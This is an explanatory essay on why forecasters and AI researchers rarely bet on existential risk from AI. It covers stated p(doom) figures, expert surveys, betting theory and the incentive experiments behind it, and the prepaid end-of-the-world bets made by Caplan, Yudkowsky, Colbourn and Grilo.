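# Why forecasters and researchers rarely bet on existential risk from AI, and what betting would reveal

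## What is being claimed, and what would it mean to bet on it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers have argued since the 2000s that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and many of them put a probability on it. In September 2026 those probabilities became a public controversy.

On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*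 (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, backed the warning in a personal capacity and added that the more senior employees worry more. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Hubinger called the risk from models already in use low and said he worried that AI may soon become able to improve itself.

Many readers did not believe he meant it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that commentators mostly took the post for a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Goedecke's blog post *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists other explanations, including a campaign for regulation and self-promotion. Some people thought nobody could sincerely hold the belief, because anyone who did would be attacking data centres rather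 than writing posts.

Goedecke finds the extinction scenario too silly to believe, but he defends the researchers' honesty. He points out that they have described the same fear for about two decades, starting when AI was still science fiction and there was no share price to raise. That is decent evidence that nobody invented the idea to raise one, but weaker evidence for the probability they give. Someone can worry for twenty years and still pick "more than 10%" because it sounds about right, without ever having made a decision that depended on it. This is why people who state surprising probabilities have long been challenged to bet money on them. Before two people can bet, they have to agree on what they are betting about.

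### What the numbers refer to

AI researchers use p(doom) to mean a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

The probability someone states can also differ from their credence, the probability they really assign to a claim. Critics suspect Hubinger of exaggerating, while Coxon claimed that executives tone down their fears for the press to sound sensible. Some people who state a number may not have a settled credence. Axios suggests that people inside a lab can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the lab hear it as they would hear the same figure from an aircraft manufacturer.

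Hubinger's statement is unusually complete because it has an event (all humans dead), a cause and a deadline. Most of the well-known estimates lack at least one of these. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, repeated his range of 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026, and Scribner reports that he described all such figures as wild guesses. In an earlier interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave the range as the chance that AI systems take control away from people, which could leave everyone alive. Journalists often present it as a chance of extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50% instead.

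Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Windows Central reported the remark and then discussed a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all", although Amodei had not specified an event or a date.

The most extreme estimates come from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Yampolskiy at 99.9% and LeCun below 0.01%. Scribner's more recent list puts Yampolskiy at 99.99% and quotes LeCun as calling doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, a comparison without a number. Neither list attaches a date to either man's view.

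Surveys at least fix the wording. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 people in October 2023. They asked some of them how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Other respondents, chosen at random, got a version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause (median 10%), or one that set a limit of 100 years (median 5%). Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents answered about 10% or more.

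Those medians are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than catastrophe from all AI causes combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the pattern suggests that the answers are rough. They also vary widely. For the general version, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

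The survey has been criticised, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One concern is that worried people were more likely to take part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median. Another concern is that people write "5%" when they mean something tiny. In a separate study by Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a person who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which of two such different answers would be the person's credence. How much of the 5% stands for literal extinction also matters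 a good deal for betting. AI Impacts concedes that this is unclear and that there is some evidence the share is low.

Forecasts from two other groups show how much the answer depends on the event and the date. Grace and colleagues cite forecasts that Karger and colleagues gathered in 2022 from AI experts and from superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from a panel of experts polled in May and June 2026. For the most serious question, the institute asked them to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

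| Who answered | Event | By when | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
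| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.08% (slow), 1% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 1% (slow), 5% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
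| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The panel's median for 2050 ranges from 1% to 62%, depending on how bad the event has to be. So a headline about "catastrophic" risk means little without the threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030, with "catastrophic" defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of these results.

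The date matters just as much. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that researchers gave in 2022 for a loss of control, but the researchers had no deadline and could count disempowerment, whereas Hubinger allowed ten years and counted only extinction. A risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century if it stayed constant. Hubinger's claim is clearly an outlier compared with the 2026 panel. He gives at least twice the probability that the median expert gives under rapid progress, for a far worse event, in less than half the time.

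### Odds, stakes and settlement

Bettors express probabilities as odds. Suppose two friends bet on whether it will rain on Saturday, at odds of 9 to 1 against. The friend betting against rain puts up $9, the friend betting on rain puts up $1, and the winner takes all $10. If they repeat the bet and it rains on one Saturday in ten, the friend betting on rain wins $9 once, loses $1 nine times and breaks even. Odds of 9 to 1 against therefore correspond to a probability of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. In general, odds of *a* to *b* against an event correspond to a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*), and a probability *p* corresponds to odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1 against.

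On this scale the researchers' median of 5% becomes 19 to 1 against, and Amodei's 25% becomes 3 to 1 against. LeCun's figure means odds longer than 9,999 to 1 against. Differences that are hard to see in percentages are clearer in odds. Yampolskiy's two reported figures are 99.9%, which leaves humanity one chance in a thousand, and 99.99%, which leaves one in ten thousand, so the fair odds for a bet with him would differ about tenfold depending on which he meant.

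With credences this far apart, a bet ought to be easy to arrange. Suppose for the moment that two people agree on an event and a date, but one gives it a probability of 10% and the other 0.01%, roughly where Hubinger and LeCun stand. If the worrier stakes $1 against the sceptic's $99, the worrier expects to gain 0.10 × $99 − 0.90 × $1, or $9. The sceptic expects to gain 0.9999 × $1 − 0.0001 × $99, or about 99 cents. Both expect to profit, which is how most bets on elections and football matches come about.

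Besides an opinion, each side of a bet needs a stake, meaning something it stands to lose, and a counterparty who is willing to take the other side and able to pay. Both sides must also agree in advance on a settlement rule defining what counts as the event, by what date, and who decides. For the rain bet, the rule might be any rainfall at the local weather station before midnight on Saturday.

Few of the p(doom) estimates describe an outcome precisely enough to write such a rule. "Really, really badly" is too vague for a judge to apply. Hinton's takeover could happen gradually, and honest people could disagree for years about whether it had happened yet. Hubinger's claim comes closest, but the parties would still have to decide whether a plague that a human terrorist designed with AI's help counts as AI killing everyone. Goedecke dismisses the difference between a catastrophe that kills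 99% of people and one that kills them all, since the same policies would make sense in either case. The difference matters for a bet, though, because survivors of the first might collect, while the second would leave no counterparty, judge or winner.

That difficulty is an obvious reason why hardly anyone has bet on extinction, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people have found partial ways around it. We still need to explain why people who disagree this sharply so rarely bet, and what others would learn if one of them did bet or refused a fair offer.

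### Sincerity and accuracy

What it would mean to bet on the claim depends on what one doubts. The critics who accused Anthropic of fear marketing doubted that Hubinger believes his own number. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Newport accepts that the researchers are sincere, and is angrier because of it, but disputes that the number is right. He thinks the agents that companies now build on large language models cannot become superintelligent by themselves. The two doubts are independent, because a sincere forecaster can be badly wrong and a publicist who picked 10% for effect could happen to be close to right.

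The result of a single bet would do very little to settle whose forecast was more accurate. Extinction would be far stronger evidence than survival, but nobody would be left to use it. Suppose an onlooker in 2026 thinks the true chance of extinction within the decade is equally likely to be 10% or practically zero. If humanity survives to 2036, the onlooker's confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was 90% likely even if that figure was right.

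A bet on extinction is mainly a test of whether people mean what they say about the risk. The stake and odds a person accepts are visible when they make the bet, before the result is known, and anyone who bets on the basis of overstated fears accepts worse odds than they think are fair. How good a test this is depends on whether money staked on extinction shows how likely the bettor thinks it is, as money staked on the weather does.

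## Why would a bet show what someone believes?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* that a bet can measure a belief, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently a few years later. Ramsey was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that most probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey thought one could find a number by looking at what a person is prepared to do. For example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is right but isn't certain, and could walk across the fields to ask someone. The less sure the traveller is, the farther it is worth walking. A bet measures belief more neatly because the stake and the possible winnings are both sums of money.

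### Credence as a price

A simple bet is a ticket that pays $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose credence in the event is 30% expects the ticket to pay 30 cents on average, so they should be glad to buy it for 20 cents, glad to sell it for 40 and indifferent at 30. On the betting account of probability, the price at which someone is indifferent is their credence. The event doesn't have to be repeatable, so the method looks suitable for something that can happen only once, such as human extinction.

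People can lie about their price. De Finetti's arrangement discourages this by having the person name a price and letting an opponent decide whether to buy or sell at that price, so only an honest price protects the person from an expected loss either way. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening but names 25 cents to sound alarming. The opponent sells them a ticket for 25 cents that they value at 10 cents, so they expect to lose 15 cents. If they instead understate the risk to sound sensible, as Coxon accuses AI executives of doing, and name 2 cents, the opponent buys the ticket from them and they expect to lose 8 cents.

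A person's prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose someone pays $0.30 for a ticket on "catastrophe" and $0.80 for a ticket on "no catastrophe". Exactly one ticket will pay, so they have spent $1.10 to receive $1 and lose $0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the person finds each bet acceptable but the bets together guarantee a loss. If the person's prices were $0.30 and $0.60, an opponent could buy both tickets from them for $0.90 and collect $1. The person avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1, and similar arguments lead to the other basic rules of probability.

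The mismatched medians in the survey of AI researchers give a more realistic example. Suppose someone put 5% on AI causing a catastrophe in any way and 10% on it causing one through loss of control, and would trade $1 tickets at those prices. An opponent could sell them the loss-of-control ticket for 10 cents and buy the any-cause ticket from them for 5 cents, leaving them 5 cents down. If loss of control leads to catastrophe, the two payouts cancel out, assuming someone survives to settle the bets. If AI causes no catastrophe, neither ticket pays. If AI causes a catastrophe in another way, the person owes a further dollar.

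A Dutch book exposes only inconsistency. Someone who assigns 10% to extinction and 90% to survival is as safe from one as someone who assigns 0.01% and 99.99%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* centres its case against p(doom) on this point. It argues that if consistency is the only requirement, a p(doom) of 50% and one of 95% both pass, and no observation could settle which is right. This is a serious objection to treating the numbers as measurements of the world, but a weaker one to using bets to check sincerity, which only requires finding out whether people would bet at the odds they announce. The essay also objects that nobody suffers for a bad p(doom), whereas a bookmaker who sets bad odds loses money. People who want researchers to bet are trying to give them a similar financial stake.

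Ramsey thought betting was a sound but inexact method. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion.

### Betting as a public norm

Ramsey and de Finetti wanted to define credence. The demand that experts bet in public came later and was more about how experts behave. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that universities reward academics for telling a story that other insiders like, whether or not it turns out to be right. He proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions, where researchers would back their claims with at least token sums and someone would keep statistics on how well each did.

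Hanson found a precedent from about 1651, when physicians whom the medical establishment kept from teaching challenged it to a bet. They proposed dividing 200 or 500 poor patients by lot between the two schools of medicine and counting the funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins.

Hanson's best illustration is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. In Hanson's scenario, Wegener offers a small bet at odds that imply at least a 20% chance of vindication. Opponents who call the theory impossible must then bet enough against it to move the odds or let the 20% stand, because ignoring or ridiculing Wegener doesn't change the odds. Betting would put the same pressure on both sides of a dispute about AI. Someone worried about AI could ask LeCun, who puts the risk below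 0.01%, to take bets at those odds.

Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later tried Hanson's idea on a smaller question. They set up a market for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015). The question suited a market well because someone was going to run the replications and learn the answer.

The slogan most often used in these arguments comes from the title of a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The post defended Nate Silver, whose forecasts for the New York Times favoured Barack Obama in that year's US presidential election. Before the election, Silver had offered one of his critics a bet, and the newspaper's public editor objected that it would help people portray him as a partisan. Tabarrok pointed out that Silver's model implied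 odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, and that if Silver believed them he should be willing to take either side of a bet at those odds. The newspaper could even stake part of his salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election.

Assigning Silver a random side of the bet would remove his reason to root for Obama, but it would be a weaker check on honesty than de Finetti's opponent, who can pick the side. A forecaster who announces 75% but believes 50% would expect to lose as much on one side as they would gain on the other. Announcing the honest number would still minimize the swings in their winnings, so a forecaster who dislikes risk would have a reason to do it. A forecaster who doesn't mind risk would be penalized for exaggerating only if an opponent could pick the side.

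Tabarrok's general argument is that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because "a bet costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter". Economists would call such a bet a costly signal.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, turned the argument into a norm that people who make public claims should be willing to bet on them. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, he says that a single bet proves little, that a long run of wins is strong evidence of good judgement, and that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, he says he wants to separate serious thinkers from frivolous ones, who vastly outnumber them and who he hopes will fall silent. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, feared that such a norm would be a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in Bet On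 It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

Many of the people who worry about extinction from AI come from a community that expects its members to bet on their beliefs. People have debated AI risk for many years on the forum LessWrong, which has a culture of betting, according to LessWrong's description of itself. Under that norm, someone who is offered a bet should generally either take it or change their mind until it no longer looks profitable, with exceptions such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. Critics who ask these people to bet are therefore often holding them to a standard their own community accepts.

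### What a bet adds to a statement

Defenders of betting usually praise several benefits together, and extinction affects each of them differently.

One benefit of betting is precision, since a bet needs a settlement rule. Tabarrok quotes the blogger Adam Ozimek, who says that much writing conveys an attitude towards a position without making any particular criticism of it. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of Caplan's bet with the AI researcher, under which the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. But this benefit doesn't depend on money, since two people could agree on such a definition without betting.

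A bet penalizes insincere talk only if the speaker stakes money or something else they would mind losing. The penalty doesn't have to wait for the result, so it can apply today to a forecast for 2036, if the stake is large enough and the speaker expects the bet to pay out as agreed.

A track record takes time to build. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of the weather, who placed about 25 bets a month with the bookmaker William Hill and won 80% of them over six months. That success rate over roughly 150 bets needs explaining, even for someone who doubts his theory. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction. A forecaster could build one on other questions, and Yudkowsky was impressed by Caplan's perfect record. But the Cosmos Institute doubts that skill at forecasting elections carries over to an event without precedent. On extinction,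 it seems reasonable to trust a proven forecaster somewhat more than an unproven one, but much less than on an election.

For extinction, then, the main thing money could add is the penalty. How well does it work?

### Publicity and offsetting bets

The economics blogger Noah Smith argued against Tabarrok's slogan in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), using two bets of his own. He bet the economist Brad DeLong that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015, and DeLong gave him odds of 50 to 1. Anyone who saw only that bet would conclude that Smith put the chance above about 2%. But Smith also took the other side in a bet with Patrick Chovanec, and gave Chovanec odds of 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 pizza dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it didn't, he would lose one dinner and win one. He could not lose overall, so the two bets together were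 worth making whatever he thought about inflation.

Smith argues more broadly that people hold bets alongside everything else they own. Someone who would hate to see a politician become president might bet on that politician as a consolation. To learn what a person believes about inflation, one would also have to look at their savings and debts. He admitted that he had made the first bet partly to publicise low inflation, and the second so that he could write about it.

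Publicity is the more worrying problem for AI, because attention is valuable to campaigners and companies. Suppose a campaigner privately puts extinction within a decade at 1%, tells reporters it is 10%, and stakes $100 at the matching odds of 9 to 1. Leaving aside whether anyone could collect, the campaigner expects to lose 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $900, or $90, which is a low price for a day of headlines. At a stake of $100,000 the expected loss is $90,000, which many campaigners would not pay. So a token bet is weak evidence of sincerity, and it gets weaker the more publicity it attracts. A commenter on Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) made a similar complaint about Caplan, asking whether all his outstanding bets came to even $1,000.

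Another commenter there defended the betting norm by arguing that people who won't risk a tiny part of their wealth on a claim should not use it to justify restricting everyone else's freedom. This argument has some appeal when applied to AI regulation, but someone could sensibly want to restrict AI and have no interest in betting on extinction, because a restriction might make extinction less likely and winning a bet would not.

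Cowen went further than Smith. He tweeted that portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". In a post on the same page as Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he compares small personal bets to cheering for a sports team. He argues that most people would be about equally content with a wide range of financial positions, so they can add a small bet for fun without thinking very hard about what they believe. To find out what people really think, he would look at whom they married, how they spend their money and how they use their time. He has since challenged people who expect AI to end the world to short the market, a position that pays off when share prices fall. Ramsey's traveller would fit Cowen's account well, as would an AI company employee whose shares are worth far more than any bet they are likely to make.

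In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (Bet On It), Caplan answered that nobody can infer a stranger's beliefs from their portfolio, since even prominent economists invest by rules of thumb that they hardly ever change. He argued that people keep their decisions in separate mental compartments, so the best way to learn what someone thinks about a question is to make them bet on it. Cowen replied that under Caplan's well-known theory that people become more rational as their private stakes rise, small bets should tell us the least.

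Tabarrok's reply is more convincing. Smith could offset one inflation bet with another because plenty of people will bet on inflation, but many bets are one-offs with no matching market. A private bet on extinction by 2036 is close to a one-off, because a worrier would struggle to find a second person to take the other side at better odds. The shares are harder to dismiss, since they might become very valuable if AI succeeds and would be worth nothing if it kills everyone. But owning them is weak evidence of whether someone's credence is 1% or 10%, because they might hold the shares at either.

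The case for inferring insincerity from a refusal to bet is weaker. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, mostly sides with Tabarrok but notes that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as he did, and presumably received far more challenges than anyone would want to handle. A contributor to Econlib compares taunting people who refuse to bet to boys daring another boy to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he refuses, though he may be refusing out of kindness.

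### Paying people for the right answer

Tabarrok also argued that theory alone could not settle the dispute, and that experiments on American politics had shown that small bets change what people say. Supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives an example from 1988. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan. Over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Either the two groups held different beliefs, or some people gave the answer that favoured their party instead of the one they believed.

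John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this by offering a reward. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes their first experiment, in which everyone answered the same political questions, but some people were also entered in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances of winning. The reward shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In a second experiment, the researchers also gave a smaller reward for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people had apparently been giving confident answers when they knew they didn't know.

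Prior and colleagues ran two national surveys, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions on topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and health insurance. In 2004 a randomly chosen group received $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 one group received $2, and another saw a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. They measured bias by counting the errors that favored a respondent's own party and subtracting those that didn't.

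| Survey and incentive | Flattering errors | Unflattering errors | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, none | 40.7% | 27.8% | 12.9 |
| 2004, $1 per correct answer | 35.4% | 27.3% | 8.1 |
| 2008, none | 38.3% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008, message about accuracy | 34.9% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| 2008, $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

Across both surveys, payment cut the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In 2008, a polite message reduced the bias about as much as money did, although the results are imprecise and the true effect of either incentive that year could be anywhere from about zero to 13 points. Perhaps the incentives worked by reminding people that the question was about facts, in which case careful wording could achieve some of what a bet does. Prior and colleagues think that some respondents knowingly misreported, while others had no answer ready and guessed in their party's favour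 until they had a reason to think harder. On that account, the incentives did more than uncover hidden answers, which is close to Ramsey's worry that offering a bet may change the belief it is supposed to measure.

Half of the 2008 questionnaires mentioned President Bush by name in the questions. Incentives had roughly half as much effect in those questionnaires, although the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, incentives may also work less well for p(doom), because that question isn't neutral either. The Cosmos Institute observes that some people adopt the term to show they belong to the group that uses it.

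Later studies have mostly found that less of the disagreement is insincere. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar also paid for correct answers. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports that they concluded the divide is largely genuine, though Peterson allowed that it might narrow more where mistakes have very serious consequences. PoliSciData summarises research by the political scientist Matthew Graham, which found that insincere answers account for only a modest part of the gap. Dolan's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025) describes a study that found signs of sincere disagreement about the economy after the 2024 election.

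Beliefs about disputed or unfamiliar matters seem especially hard to shift. Graham and Yair (2023) encouraged people to answer honestly about whether fraud had decided the 2020 election. Among Republicans, none of the effects exceeded two percentage points, and three of the five went in the wrong direction. They note that payments have generally worked better than appeals to honesty, so some respondents may still have been pretending. But Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, did offer incentives, and found that people still believed claims they had not seen before. Their explanation is that people who can't easily check a new claim rely on their political leanings and sincerely believe the result.

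Extinction from AI is more like that last case than like the unemployment rate, because it has no precedent and nobody can look up the answer. If the comparison holds, many worriers and many sceptics got their numbers largely from the people around them, but would still sincerely stick to those numbers when offered money.

The experiments make it reasonable to suspect that people inflate or deflate some stated probabilities for effect, but the results don't show how much to correct any one person's estimate. The 55% reduction is a change in the gap between two large groups answering political questions, so we can't use it to work out how much of Hubinger's 10% is sincere. Even if half of it were for show, the remaining 5% would be at least 500 times LeCun's figure, and most of the disagreement would still be unexplained.

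Respondents in these studies also faced a much easier bet than anyone who bets on extinction. They could win a few dollars but could not lose any of their own. Official statistics determined who was right, so even a respondent who distrusted the government could give its figure and take the money. At the end of the same survey, Prior and colleagues told people how many questions they had answered correctly. Someone who bets on extinction within a decade may have to wait ten years for a result, and if they are right they won't be alive to collect.

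## How do you bet on an event that would leave no one to pay?

An ordinary bet on extinction fails because the person who bets on it can't collect if they win. Suppose a worrier stakes $1 against a sceptic's $99 that AI will kill everyone by 2036. If humanity survives, the worrier pays $1. If it doesn't, the sceptic owes $99, but both of them are dead. The worrier can only lose money, so they should refuse the bet whether they think extinction is 90% or 1% likely. The sceptic should accept at any odds, because they will never have to pay. An onlooker therefore can't infer what either person believes from whether they take the bet.

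The usual solution is a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays the pessimist now and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the catastrophe hasn't happened. As Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), a pessimist who turns out to be right has had extra money to spend before the catastrophe.

### The bets on record

The best-known prepaid bet is the one Caplan made with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, the debt and the claim to it pass to the two men's heirs, and neither man can argue that the world has already ended and everyone is living in a simulation. Yudkowsky would officially still owe the money if something other than AI ended the world, but Caplan said he would happily have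 bet on all causes at the same odds, since he couldn't collect after any apocalypse.

Yudkowsky explained in a comment under the announcement that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world to exploit that winning streak. He was partly joking, and he warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view. The most famous bet on extinction from AI is therefore poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. Another commenter said they had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives it.

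*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet, made in 2024. Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he came to prefer animal welfare and looked for a bet that would raise money for it. Greg Colbourn, an investor, had told him that AI with human-level general abilities was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, in January 2028 they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

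Colbourn made a similar arrangement in March 2025 with a forum user called bruce, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation. The post *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) gives the terms. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. The threshold solves the problem of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, because Colbourn would owe the survivors nothing.

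In 2026 Colbourn also bet with Caplan, who paid him $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan says nobody else had tried to make the bet with him since Yudkowsky, although Colbourn wrote in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan.

### The break-even probability

How sure of extinction must a pessimist be for one of these bets to be worth taking? Suppose they receive *X* now and must repay *Y* in *T* years. Because *Y* rises with inflation, the relevant interest rate is the real rate *r*, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Assume for now that money is equally useful to the pessimist at all times, apart from the interest it can earn.

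To have *Y* ready in *T* years, the pessimist needs to set aside *Y*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. They expect to pay only if humanity survives, which they think has a probability of 1 − *p*. The expected cost in today's money is therefore (1 − *p*) × *Y*/(1 + *r*)^*T*, and the bet is worth taking if *X* is at least that much. Rearranging gives the condition

*p* ≥ 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *Y*.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the credence at which the pessimist is indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it.

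Yudkowsky received $100 and owes $200 after 13 years. If he could earn no real interest, his break-even probability of extinction would be 1 − 100/200, or 50%. At 2% real interest, the $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the break-even probability would fall to 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 would grow to $200, so the break-even probability would be about zero. Caplan said he saw the bet as primarily about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

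Caplan's 2026 bet also doubles the money, but in less than four years. If we round the term up to four years, Colbourn's $250 would grow to about $271 at 2%, so the break-even probability is 46%.

| Pessimist and optimist | Paid now | Owed later | Break-even at 0% | At 2% | At 5.5% | Real rate at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 after 13 years | 50% | 35% | About 0% | 5.5% |
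| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after 3.67 years | 50% | 46% | 39% | 21% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 after about 4 years | 50% | 46% | 38% | 19% |

These deals differ more than their break-even probabilities at a 0% discount rate suggest. Yudkowsky is in effect borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, while Colbourn is borrowing at about 20%, and the two instalments he promised bruce also work out at about 20%. Someone would normally have to be far more pessimistic, or have a much shorter timeline, to borrow on Colbourn's terms.

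Grilo notes that Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, so Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at slightly under 50%. He expected to lose a little money ignoring interest, or to gain a little at a real interest rate of 2%. But he also wrote that he expected his investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if humanity survived. Anyone who expects that should want the money even if they think extinction is impossible, because the investments would cover the repayment. So an onlooker who doesn't know what return Colbourn expects can't infer from the bet's terms how likely he thinks extinction is.

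### A loan with no security

The economist Scott Sumner, in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, doubted that the bet was more than a loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He was largely right, because a worrier who wants money before the end can borrow it, and should compare the cost of the prepaid bet with a bank's interest rate. The worrier's credence in extinction doesn't affect that comparison, because extinction would wipe out both debts. Someone who can borrow at 8% should prefer the bank to a bet that costs 20%, whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%.

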